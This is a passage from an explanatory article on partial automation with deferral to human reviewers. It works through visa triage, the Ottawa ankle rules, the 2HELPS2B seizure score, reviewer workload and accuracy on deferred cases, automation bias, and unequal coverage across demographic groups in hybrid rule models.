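Lawyers also worry about what happens to the deferred files. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each application. She argues that they look for reasons to refuse a file once the system has marked it as high-risk. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, says applicants have no formal way to challenge their tier. IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a recommendation to refuse, and does not show them the system's analysis. But an officer who receives a file without an eligibility approval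 can guess that it probably was not in Tier 1. This guess is less certain because officers also receive some Tier 1 files as blind checks. No independent review has yet examined whether the triage leads to uneven outcomes for different groups.

### The Ottawa ankle rules

Most people who go to an emergency department with an injured ankle have not broken it. Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani (2006), in *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran*, put the share with a clinically significant fracture at about 15%, although doctors send almost all of these patients for an X-ray. The Ottawa ankle rules use a short examination to identify patients who can go without one. A patient with pain around the ankle bones needs an X-ray only if at least one of these is true:

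- The rear edge or tip of the outer ankle bone hurts when the doctor presses it.
- The rear edge or tip of the inner ankle bone hurts when the doctor presses it.
- The patient could not take four steps just after the injury and cannot do so in the emergency department.

A similar list covers the middle of the foot. A man whose swollen ankle hurts only at the front does not need an X-ray if he can limp across the room. If pressing the tip of the outer ankle bone hurts, he gets one even though he can walk.

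Yazdani and colleagues tested the rules on 200 patients, 37 of whom had fractures. The rules identified all 37 (100% sensitivity) and would have spared 66 of the 163 patients without a fracture (40.5% specificity). Coverage was therefore 33% (66 of 200).

This result offers limited reassurance because the numbers are small. By the binomial limit used earlier for setting thresholds, no misses in 37 fractures is compatible with a miss rate of up to 7.8%. Among patients spared an X-ray, the limit is 4.4%, or about one undetected fracture for every 23 people sent home without an X-ray. *Clinical Value of the Ottawa Ankle Rules for Diagnosis of Fractures* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2013) describes the rules' sensitivity as nearly perfect, which is a safer summary than 100%.

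Results in ordinary emergency departments may fall short of these studies for two reasons. In the study by Wang and colleagues in China, orthopaedic specialists examined the patients. A junior doctor may press the wrong spot or misjudge how much it hurts, and an error in either direction changes the result. The researchers also had to X-ray the patients after the examination to find out whether the rules missed anything, so the study measured how many X-rays the rules could save rather than how many they did save.

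A doctor can ignore the rules and order an X-ray anyway, perhaps because the patient expects one. Gomes, Chau and colleagues audited referrals at a South Australian emergency department and analysed what made doctors more likely to refer patients who did not meet the criteria (*Adequacy of clinical information in X-ray referrals for traumatic ankle injury*, 2020). Every such referral lowers coverage. If doctors in the Iranian study had X-rayed half of the 66 patients anyway, coverage would have fallen from 33% to 16.5% under the same rules.

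### 2HELPS2B

Some seriously ill patients have seizures without visible convulsions, which doctors can detect only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Monitoring everyone for days is expensive and uncomfortable, and ties up machines that other patients need. Doctors can use the 2HELPS2B score, based on the first hour of the recording, to decide how long to continue. Rudin and other researchers created the score in 2017 using an algorithm that learns whole-number points from past cases, so that a doctor can add them up by hand.

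| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Rhythmic or repeating patterns faster than two per second | 1 |
| Isolated epilepsy-like discharges | 1 |
| Any of three specified patterns, such as slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of those patterns | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts that resemble the start of a seizure | 2 |

Suppose a woman with a brain infection had a seizure before she reached hospital. Her first hour of EEG shows slow rhythmic waves on one side, at 1.5 per second, and nothing else of concern. She gets one point for the seizure and one for the waves. QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score*, an online reference for doctors, gives a 27% risk of a seizure within 72 hours for a score of 2, and recommends 24 hours of monitoring. Without the earlier seizure, her score would be 1, her risk 12%, and the recommended monitoring 12 hours.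 With neither the seizure nor the waves, her score would be 0 and her risk 5%, and monitoring could stop after the first hour.

The published risks fit a simple formula:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − score))

Each point therefore multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. A score of 3 means an even chance, and a score of 5 means 88%. The recommended times are meant to keep the risk of an undetected seizure below 5%.

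Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested the score on patients whose data were not used to develop it. They concluded that a clean one-hour recording is an adequate screen for patients with no earlier seizures. The score also seems to lose little accuracy by being simple. In *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients*, it had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.84 for a combination of EEG and clinical factors, and the difference was not statistically significant. Clinical factors alone had an AUROC of 0.65.

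Coverage depends heavily on which patients receive an EEG. If only a score of 0 counts as settled, the 2HELPS2B score settled 57% of 235 cases in *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU*. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the score's introduction at three hospital campuses in Texas. After the introduction, 16 of 119 adults (13%) scored 0, compared with 14 of 55 (25%) in the two months before.

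The Texas study also shows how far practice can fall short of a rule's recommendations. From January 2025, specialists were supposed to put the score and the recommended monitoring time in their reports, but the treating doctors still chose when to stop monitoring. The table gives the average hours of monitoring for patients who had no seizures.

| Score | Before | After | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
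| 0 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 22.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 24 |

Valaparla and colleagues report a 22.5% reduction. That figure matches the fall from 28 hours in December, the higher of the two months before the change, to 21.7 hours in February, the lowest month after it. A fairer comparison applies the earlier averages to the later group's mix of scores, which gives a fall from 28.0 to 22.6 hours, or 19%. If the doctors had followed the recommendations exactly, the average would have been 14.8 hours. The hospitals achieved about two fifths of the possible reduction, and patients who scored 0 still had more than 16 times the recommended monitoring.

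Some of the extra monitoring was probably sensible. Patients often had long recordings after cardiac arrest, and the score does not apply to them, according to QxMD's page. Doctors may use the EEG to judge these patients' chances of recovery, and heavy sedation can affect the recording.

The evidence on safety is harder to interpret. The 101 patients in the later group had no seizures during monitoring because the researchers had removed everyone who did. More usefully, all 18 patients removed for seizures had scored above 2. No patient with a score of 0, 1 or 2 had a recorded seizure, although the published risks imply that about 17 of the 101 would have one within 72 hours. Most of them were monitored for only about a day, which explains part of the gap. A later search of their records also found no visible seizures, but it could not have found the silent ones that EEG is used to detect.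 Either these patients had a much lower risk than those in the original research, or some seizures went undetected.

### What a single permitted decision does to coverage and harm

| | Visa triage | Ottawa ankle rules | 2HELPS2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only decision allowed | Approve eligibility | No X-ray | Stop after one hour |
| Coverage | Not published | 33% in Iran | 13% to 57% |
| Ceiling on coverage | About 50% in 2025 | 81.5% in Iran | About 85% in Texas |
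| Error among settled cases | About 1% disagreement with officers | None in 66, so below 4.4% | About 5% predicted |
| Possible mistake | Approving an ineligible visitor | Missing a fracture | Missing a seizure |

Coverage in both medical systems is far below its ceiling, which is the share of patients who turned out to have no fracture or no seizure. The ankle rules could in principle have spared 163 of the 200 Iranian patients an X-ray, but they spared 66. The other 97 had a warning sign without a fracture. Stricter criteria for ordering an X-ray would raise coverage but also miss more fractures, so the designers accepted low coverage in exchange for very few misses.

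The same data show why the rules should not be used to diagnose fractures. If a hospital diagnosed a fracture in every patient the rules did not exempt from an X-ray, coverage would rise to 100%, but 97 of those 134 diagnoses would be wrong and overall accuracy would be 51.5%. A warning sign justifies taking an X-ray, but not putting a leg in plaster. Similarly, a 2HELPS2B score of 2 justifies a day of monitoring, but 73% of patients with that score will not have a seizure in the next three days.

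One-sided automation limits harm because deferred cases are handled as they would have been without the system. A patient whom the ankle rules don't clear gets the X-ray she would have had anyway, so the institution needs to watch for only one kind of mistake. How serious that mistake is depends on which decision the institution automates. Canada automates approvals, which favour the applicant, and an officer can still correct a wrong one before issuing the visa. The two medical systems automate the riskier decision. A missed fracture or seizure harms the patient and nobody may look again, so these systems need a much lower error rate than a system that can only order extra tests.

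The protection also depends on deferred cases being handled as they were before automation. An X-ray shows the same bones whatever the reason for taking it, but a visa officer who suspects that the system declined to approve a file may judge it less favourably. The applicant can then be worse off than if IRCC had not automated any decisions.

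## Sending the remaining cases to people

Even a system with high coverage can leave people a lot of work. If an institution receives 10,000 cases a day and its rules decide 80% of them, 2,000 remain. At five minutes each, these take about 167 hours to review, so 24 people would each need to spend about seven hours a day on them. If coverage drops from 80% to just 78%, staff have 10% more cases to review.

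Deferred cases also tend to take longer than others, so coverage overstates the time saved. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied images from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. They estimate that deferring 1% of the images would cut a month's work from 302 hours to about three. The 302 hours assumes ten seconds for each of 109,000 images, but they also say that easy images take about one second. If the deferred 1% take ten seconds each and the rest take one, the whole job takes about 33 hours, and the deferred images account for about three of those hours.

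### When the queue is full

Suppose staff can review only 1,500 of the 2,000 cases deferred each day. If the deferral rule stays the same, the backlog grows by 500 a day, and after 20 working days it amounts to almost seven days' work.

The alternative is to defer fewer cases. The system ranks the cases by how much more accurate staff are likely to be than the model, and defers the top 1,500. If staff have an advantage of 12 percentage points on the last of these, 12 points becomes the threshold in the rule for a fallible recipient, even if a review would be worthwhile for any advantage above 5 points. The model then decides some cases that staff would have decided better.

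A rule list does not decide the other 500 cases. With a Companion Rule List, the institution could move the stopping point further down the list on busy days, but this would mean using less accurate rules. Any error guarantee must then cover both the normal and busy-day stopping points.

A fixed threshold cannot adapt to such changes. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts each. In their model, the system provisionally keeps or removes each post and decides whether to queue it for review. It queues a post if the weighted loss expected over the post's lifetime without review exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. People therefore review some posts on quiet days that the system would decide alone on busy days.

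They also object to sending reviewers whichever posts are closest to the borderline. Suppose every post of one type does a harm of 1, while posts of another type are evenly split between a harm of 10 and a benefit of 12. Both types are equally close to zero on average. Reviewing the first type never changes a decision, but reviewing the second avoids an average loss of 5 per post. The model assumes that reviewers are always right, so it can help decide when to use their time but not which of them to ask.

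### Dividing cases among reviewers

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) also accounts for differences between reviewers. Its system estimates each fraud analyst's chance of being right on each case, then assigns a whole batch at once to maximise the expected number of correct decisions, within a limit on each analyst's workload. A simpler method takes the cases in order and gives each to the best analyst who still has time. The following example, in which each analyst can take only one case, shows how the simpler method can go wrong.

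| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

The simple method gives case 1 to A and leaves case 2 to B, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping them gives 1.80.

Alves and colleagues tested the system on synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, then nine simulated analysts and a classifier each decided roughly a tenth of them. The table shows the weighted errors per 100 flagged applications, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a false alarm as 0.057.

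| Who decides | 5% of legitimate applications flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (reject all) | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Best analyst with time left | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Whole batch planned together | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Across six scenarios with different costs and flagging rates, Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%, roughly the gap between the last two rows. In one scenario, the system was not clearly better than random assignment. They attribute the gain to modelling the analysts jointly, but the two methods also assign cases differently, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

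They also argue against training the classifier and the deferral rule together. A classifier that has specialised in the cases it keeps will do badly on the others, and it has to decide some of those whenever staff are absent.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong estimate

Reviewers can be much less accurate on the deferred cases than they are overall. In the data that Bondi and colleagues used, individual volunteers had agreed with the consensus label on 96.1% of images. When other people judged 80 deferred images without any information from the system, they were right on 58.4%, where guessing would give 50%. This comparison exaggerates the drop, because the researchers chose images so that the model was right on exactly half, and the participants had only brief training. But people did tend to struggle with the same images as the model. They were right on 66.3% of the images that it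 classified correctly and 50.5% of the others, without seeing its answer.

Deferred cases are not always harder for people. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on human answers to predict which distorted photographs people classify well. The model deferred an image only if it predicted that a person would do better. In an experiment with 196 participants, people who received the deferred images were more accurate and more satisfied with the task than people who received a random selection. Knowing that a model had chosen the images made no difference.

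Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the X-rays in the training data showed a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the X-rays with the condition. If 3.2% of all patients have a collapsed lung, they make up 12% to 16% of the deferred cases.

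A reviewer's accuracy depends on the share of patients who have the condition, even if her error rates stay the same. Consider a radiologist who detects 80% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 95% of other patients. Her accuracy is 94.5% on the full caseload and 92.9% on a queue where 14% have the condition. On that queue, 72% of her positive findings are correct, compared with 35% on the full caseload. An institution should therefore record the rates of missed cases and false alarms separately, although these rates may also change with the mix of patients.

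Pesenti and colleagues tested this by asking 226 people to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each type. In the other two groups, 90% of the images were of one type. Participants received no feedback and were not told the mix. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages.

| Group | Right on smooth | Right on non-smooth | Right overall |
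|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever type was common. The groups did not differ significantly overall, probably because the test gives both types equal weight. Averaged that way, all three groups scored between 72% and 75%. But a reviewer with a skewed queue mostly sees the common type, so an institution would experience the drop of about ten points shown in the last column.

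Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and became suspicious of long runs of the same answer. In the skewed groups, the longer the run before someone changed their answer, the more likely the change was to be wrong. Earlier research on airport screening and mammography found the opposite problem, with people missing targets because they were rare. An institution cannot assume either pattern will apply to its own staff, but both are reasons to measure staff accuracy on the cases they actually receive.

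### What to tell the reviewer

Bondi and colleagues also tested whether to tell reviewers that the model had deferred a case and what it would have predicted. Each of their 198 participants judged 20 images under each of four conditions. Accuracy was 58.4% when participants were told neither and 61.9% when they were told only that the model had deferred. The published averages imply about 59% when they were told both, and about 56% when they were told only the prediction.

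The researchers think knowing about the deferral made people concentrate harder. Seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images where the model was right, but lowered it by 8.7 points where the model was wrong. By these figures, showing the prediction improves overall accuracy only if the model is right on more than 63% of the deferred cases. It was right on 57.7% of the full set of deferred images, so showing the prediction would still have lowered accuracy slightly. The researchers do not expect the same pattern in every task.

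*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment on medical decisions, which found a drawback to announcing a deferral. The experiment gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and each disease had its own treatment. Clinicians judged three patients alone and then six with an AI system. For a random half of the clinicians, the system showed all its predictions. For the rest, it withheld the wrong ones, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the diseases for which the system would have withheld its prediction.

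| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about the original level, but missed treatments stayed 11 points higher. That increase was statistically significant, though tiredness may account for some of it because every clinician judged the patients without AI first. The difference in overall accuracy, 62% versus 55%, was not statistically significant.

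Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral to mean that the disease was absent, even though all of them had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other diseases. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests practice may help, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people.

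The two experiments may differ because of their settings. The wildlife participants answered one question about each image, while the clinicians saw advice on only part of a case. Systems that defer single concepts, such as Pugnana and colleagues' bird classifier, are more like the clinicians' setting. Their designers should check which errors increase, because overall accuracy can hide a rise in missed treatments.

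### Judging a reviewer from a few decisions

To send a case to the right person, the system needs an estimate of each reviewer's accuracy on that kind of case. A reviewer who was right on 40 of 50 decisions could have a true accuracy from about 66% to 90%. If those 50 decisions are spread evenly over ten kinds of case, there are only five of each, and a reviewer who got all five right could still have a true accuracy of 55% on that kind.

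One remedy, used by Alves and colleagues, is to train a single model on all the analysts' past decisions, with the analyst's identity as one of its inputs. The model needs less data to learn patterns that the analysts share, and each past case needs a decision from only one analyst. Each simulated analyst still had about 2,900 past decisions. In the scenarios where a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a false alarm, the model's estimates of who would be right were no better than chance.

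Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, use far fewer decisions:

1. A network turns a small set of an expert's past decisions, with the correct answers, into a numerical summary of that expert.
2. A second network uses the summary to predict whether the expert would be right on a new image.
3. The system applies these predictions to the rest of the training images and learns its deferral rule from the resulting artificial decisions.
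4. When a new expert arrives, 50 past decisions are enough to adapt the rule without retraining it.

On a standard set of small photographs, with 100 labelled decisions per expert, the system classified about 89% of images correctly. Its deliberately weak classifier was right on 76.3%, and an expert alone on roughly 80%. A simpler method that treated all experts alike reached 85.8%, so much of the gain did not depend on knowing the individual expert.

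The ten experts were simulated, and each was always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two. This pattern is easy to learn from a few examples, but Ramgolam and colleagues warn that inconsistent decisions in the initial sample can badly damage the results. With experts who knew only two classes, the system did 3.6 points worse than the classifier alone. A hospital with inconsistent or weak reviewers is unlikely to see similar gains from 100 decisions.

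Reviewers also change shifts, leave and get tired. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, developed a method that updates its choices after every case and considers only the experts available at the time. It receives feedback only on whether the chosen expert or model was right, so it sometimes chooses at random to gather information about the others. They proved that its average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed rule of the same simple type. In general, the bound on the gap shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases. The method also needs this feedback soon after each decision, and a lender deciding on a ten-year loan will not have it that soon.

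### Responsibility without time or information

Critics can object that deferral makes people responsible for the hardest cases without giving them what they need to decide well. Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier argument that a model gives the expert no help with the cases it defers, so the expert has to resolve these harder cases alone. Short staffing can make this worse. If the institution in the opening example hires 12 reviewers instead of 24, each case gets two and a half minutes. The institution can still report that a person made the decision, and critics make a similar point about Canada's visa officers.

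Getting more of the hard cases can also lower a good reviewer's overall accuracy. Suppose one analyst is right on 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones, while a colleague is right on 90% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones. If 80% of the cases the system sends the first analyst are hard, but only 20% of the colleague's are, their overall scores are 79% and 85%. A manager who compares only these scores will reward the colleague, even though the first analyst is more accurate on both easy and hard cases.

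**Showing the rules that nearly matched** would give reviewers some of the missing information. For the 22-year-old woman with one prior crime, a reviewer could see that the third COMPAS rule would have predicted no re-offence if she had been 30 or over. This explains the deferral and directs attention to her age. It also suggests an answer that the rule does not support at her age, and judging by the wildlife experiment, some reviewers would probably follow it. To reduce that risk, reviewers could record a judgement before seeing the rule. *Should I stay or should I show?* describes a similar system by Ma and colleagues. When the system predicts that the person is more likely to be right than the AI, it either shows only the explanation and withholds the recommendation, or reveals the recommendation after the person has decided.

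**Mixing in covered cases** would make the queue more like the full caseload. The galaxy experiment gives this some support, because people did best overall with an even mix, but correcting a skewed queue takes a lot of reviewing time. If 1,800 of the 2,000 deferred cases have one outcome and 200 the other, balancing them takes 1,600 extra cases and 133 hours a day. The system would also have to guess the outcomes to choose which cases to add. Adding cases may lower morale too, since Hemmer and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with randomly chosen images than with ones that suited their abilities. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers what mix to expect, which would take almost no extra work, though they have not tested it.

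**Random second reviews** would make comparisons between analysts fairer. Alves and colleagues propose occasionally giving every analyst some randomly selected cases, which would also provide fresh data for the deferral rule. They did not test this either. Having a second person review 5% of the 2,000 deferred cases would add 100 reviews, or about eight hours of work, a day. Each of 24 reviewers would then make about 83 comparable decisions in 20 working days, enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about nine percentage points. The institution would still need to know the correct answers, because two reviewers who agree may both be wrong.

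## Who gets a transparent decision and who does not

The three COMPAS rules leave everyone under 24 to the black box. A 22-year-old therefore never gets a reason they can check, whatever their record, while a 45-year-old may. Jabbar Zare and colleagues treat this difference as a fairness problem separate from whether the predictions are fair.

They define interpretability coverage disparity as the largest difference in coverage between any two demographic groups:

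disparity = highest group coverage − lowest group coverage

It is 0 if the rules decide the same share of cases in every group, and 1 if they decide every case in one group and none in another.

Their second measure concerns individuals. Training on slightly different data can produce another model that is just as accurate but covers different people. If f is the share of such models whose rules cover a particular person, then

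arbitrariness = 1 − 2 × |f − ½|

This value is 0 if all or none of the models cover her, and 1 if exactly half do. The following invented example has four equally accurate models and four people in two groups.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Share of models covering the person | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (group 1) | Rules | Rules | Rules | Rules | 100% | 0 |
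| Bea (group 1) | Rules | Black box | Rules | Black box | 50% | 1 |
| Carl (group 2) | Rules | Black box | Black box | Black box | 25% | 0.5 |
| Dan (group 2) | Black box | Rules | Black box | Black box | 25% | 0.5 |
| Disparity | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | | |

Model 1 gives a transparent decision to everyone in group 1 and half of group 2, so its disparity is 0.5. An institution could choose model 2 and have no disparity. Bea would still be unlucky, because model 2 would defer her case, while two of the other three models would have given her a transparent decision.

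### How large the disparities are

The 2026 study tested Hybrid Rule Sets, Companion Rule Lists and both versions of HybridCORELS on the COMPAS, Adult and census employment data. For each method and data set, the researchers chose ten settings meant to produce different levels of coverage. They trained a model with each setting on the original training data and on each of 1,000 resamples of it, which gave 10,010 models per method and data set. They then removed duplicates, sorted the remaining models into four bands of coverage, and kept those with training accuracy within about 1% of the band's reference model. They measured disparities by age, sex and race on the 20% of records they had held back.

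Disparities were substantial in nearly every combination of method, data set and characteristic, and close to 1 in several. With Hybrid Rule Sets on the COMPAS data, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than other racial groups at every level of overall coverage.

Disparities were usually largest when overall coverage was between 25% and 75%. Depending on the method, this rise and fall was statistically significant in six to eight of the nine combinations of data set and characteristic. Part of the pattern arises because coverage limits how large the disparity can be. If two groups are the same size and the rules cover 10% of all cases, the disparity cannot exceed 0.2, even if everyone covered belongs to one group. At 50% coverage it can reach 1. The significance tests compare retrained models on the same three data sets, so they are weak evidence about other data.

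The same arithmetic partly explains why arbitrariness was also highest at medium coverage. If the models cover the average person 10% of the time, average arbitrariness cannot exceed 0.2. Each band also mixes models with different overall coverage, such as 30% and 45%, so some people switch between the rules and the black box because the developer asked for more coverage, not because of chance differences in the data.

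### Rules that name age or sex

One cause is visible in the rules themselves. Ferry and colleagues print four example models for the Texas employment data, one from each method. All four use age and three use sex. The Hybrid Rule Sets model has only two rules:

1. In the middle age band with no cognitive difficulty: predict employed.
2. In the highest age band: predict not employed.

These rules cover everyone in the highest age band and nobody in the lowest, so the disparity across the three bands is 1. Overall coverage is still 64.3%.

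A rule list from HybridCORELS-Pre similarly divides people by sex. It predicts that a householder's husband is employed unless he is disabled and in the highest age band. A householder's wife who is below the highest age band and has no bachelor's degree matches no rule, so the black box decides her case.

Removing age and sex from the rules would not guarantee equal coverage, because other features differ between groups. Rudin pointed out that age and criminal history correlate with race in the COMPAS data. Rules that mostly cover older people with few prior crimes can therefore produce a racial disparity without using race. Jabbar Zare and colleagues have not traced the causes of the disparities they found, and leave this for future work.

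### Capping the disparity

The same researchers added a cap on disparity in the training data to HybridCORELS. With the cap at 0.05, disparities on new data were much smaller and varied less between models. Accuracy fell slightly in some settings and rose in others, and the rule lists were at most slightly longer. When the researchers varied the cap on sex disparity in the COMPAS data from 0.01 to 1 (no cap), accuracy hardly changed. Many rule lists are about equally accurate, so the search can usually find one that treats the groups more evenly with little loss of accuracy.

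A cap alone would let a developer equalise coverage by taking transparent decisions away from the better-served group. HybridCORELS limits this by setting a minimum for overall coverage. If two equal groups have coverage of 80% and 40% and the minimum is 60%, the system cannot lower the first group's coverage to 40% to match the second. A trivial solution can still satisfy both the cap and the minimum. The search starts from a single rule that gives everyone the more common outcome, which has full coverage and no disparity. A developer who combines a strict cap with a short time limit (the researchers allowed five minutes) should check that the search has found something better than this rule.

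The cap often made the predictions fairer too. The study used two standard measures, the largest gap between groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction and the same gap among people whose true outcome is positive. For HybridCORELS-Post at the highest coverage on COMPAS, tightening the cap on sex disparity from 0.25 to 0.05 reduced the first gap from about 0.22 to 0.16 and the second from about 0.25 to 0.18. In other settings the improvement was small or inconsistent.

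The cap did not reduce arbitrariness. It controls how many people in each group the rules cover, but not which people, so Bea's treatment could still depend on which records happened to be in the training data. An algorithm that trains one model at a time cannot calculate arbitrariness, because doing so requires comparing many models. Jabbar Zare and colleagues suggest borrowing from research on making decision trees more stable, but they have not tried it.

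### How deferral can widen gaps in accuracy

Groups with equal coverage can still get decisions of unequal quality. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that letting a model abstain when it is unsure can raise its average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. Abstaining can even lower accuracy for the group that already had the lowest.

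In the following invented example, each group has 100 people, and the model decides only the cases where its confidence is above a threshold.

| Group | All cases: right, wrong | Kept cases: right, wrong | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84, 16 | 50, 2 | 84% | 96% |
| B | 60, 40 | 23, 11 | 60% | 68% |
| C | 40, 60 | 11, 23 | 40% | 32% |

Jones and colleagues define a case's margin as the model's confidence if it is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. Deferring unsure cases removes those with margins near zero. The table assumes that each group's margins follow a bell curve of the same width. Most of group A's curve is well above zero, so deferral removes most of the mistakes and leaves many correct answers. Most of group C's curve is below zero, so the cases that remain are mainly confident mistakes. If A makes up 80% of the caseload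 and the others 10% each, deferral raises average accuracy from 77% to 90% but widens the gap between A and C from 44 to 64 points.

Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric curves, including this one, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts at 50% or more and lowers it otherwise. A group that starts above 50% can still fall further behind, as B does here.

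The same effects appeared in five collections of images and text. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. In the other three collections, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

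Each group was defined by the true answer and a misleading feature, not by demographics. One example is patients who had fluid around the lungs but no chest tube. Doctors often treat the fluid with a tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The researchers chose data sets where models were known to fail in this way, so gaps between men and women, or between racial groups, may often be smaller.

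Training the model to do well on the group where it performs worst largely solved the problem, and abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires records of who belongs to which group.

Later research has measured coverage as well as accuracy. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) points out that a group's error rate can look good only because the model abstained on most of its members. The paper therefore reports how far the least-covered group falls below overall coverage, and gives no error rate for a group with fewer than 25 answered cases. Even when all 25 answers are correct, the interval it uses still allows an error rate of about 13%. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), small groups are also at a disadvantage when deferral depends on confidence.

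Deferral rates do not always differ between groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), systems that predict students' answers abstained on 19–22% of cases for every gender, but on 15–18% for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones.

Deferral is also a poor way to make outcomes fairer unless the developer designs it for that purpose. In the tests in *FairlyUncertain* (2024), abstaining reduced errors but did not balance outcomes between groups, and methods that never abstained scored best on five of six fairness measures. The method in *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) sets each group's deferral rate and limits differences in predictions between groups. It can adjust an existing classifier using only unlabelled cases. The method in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) rejects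 predictions that look unfair as well as uncertain ones.

Guaranteeing a maximum error rate for each group can mean that the system decides far fewer cases. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), separate thresholds reduced violations of the limit from 9–11% to zero, but the share of questions the system answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. The groups in that test were difficulty levels of exam questions, so the drop could be quite different for demographic groups.

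### Is equal coverage the right aim?

Bad rules can easily equalise coverage. A developer could close much of the age gap in the COMPAS list by adding a fourth rule that predicts re-offence for everyone under 24. Suppose 55% of them do re-offend, and the random forest is right about 63% of them. For every 1,000 people under 24, the new rule would misclassify 450, all of them wrongly predicted to re-offend, while the forest would misclassify 370. The woman of 22 would have a reason she could read, but she could do little with it beyond checking that her age was recorded correctly.

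*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) makes a more general argument against simple rules. Suppose a college ranks applicants without reading their essays, and that among applicants with the same grades, those with strong essays deserve a score of 0.9 and the others 0.5. Eight of ten applicants from well-resourced schools have strong essays, but only three of ten from poorer schools do. Without the essays, all 20 get the average score of 0.72, and the three strong applicants from poorer schools cannot stand out. Reading those three essays and ranking the applicants who wrote them higher would improve both the quality of the students admitted and the share from poorer schools.

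The simple ranking also gives the college a reason to consider the type of school. The average is 0.82 for one group and 0.62 for the other, so scoring applicants by school would be more accurate but would hurt everyone from the poorer schools. The type of school would be irrelevant if the college read the essays. Something similar may explain why short rules so often use age or sex, which can stand in for details that a two-condition rule cannot include.

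Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple score of this kind, some more complex score is better in both respects. However, their proof assumes that the more complex score can use applicants' true merits. A real black box trained on biased or sparse records might be worse for the disadvantaged group than a simple rule, so an institution has to compare the two on its own data.

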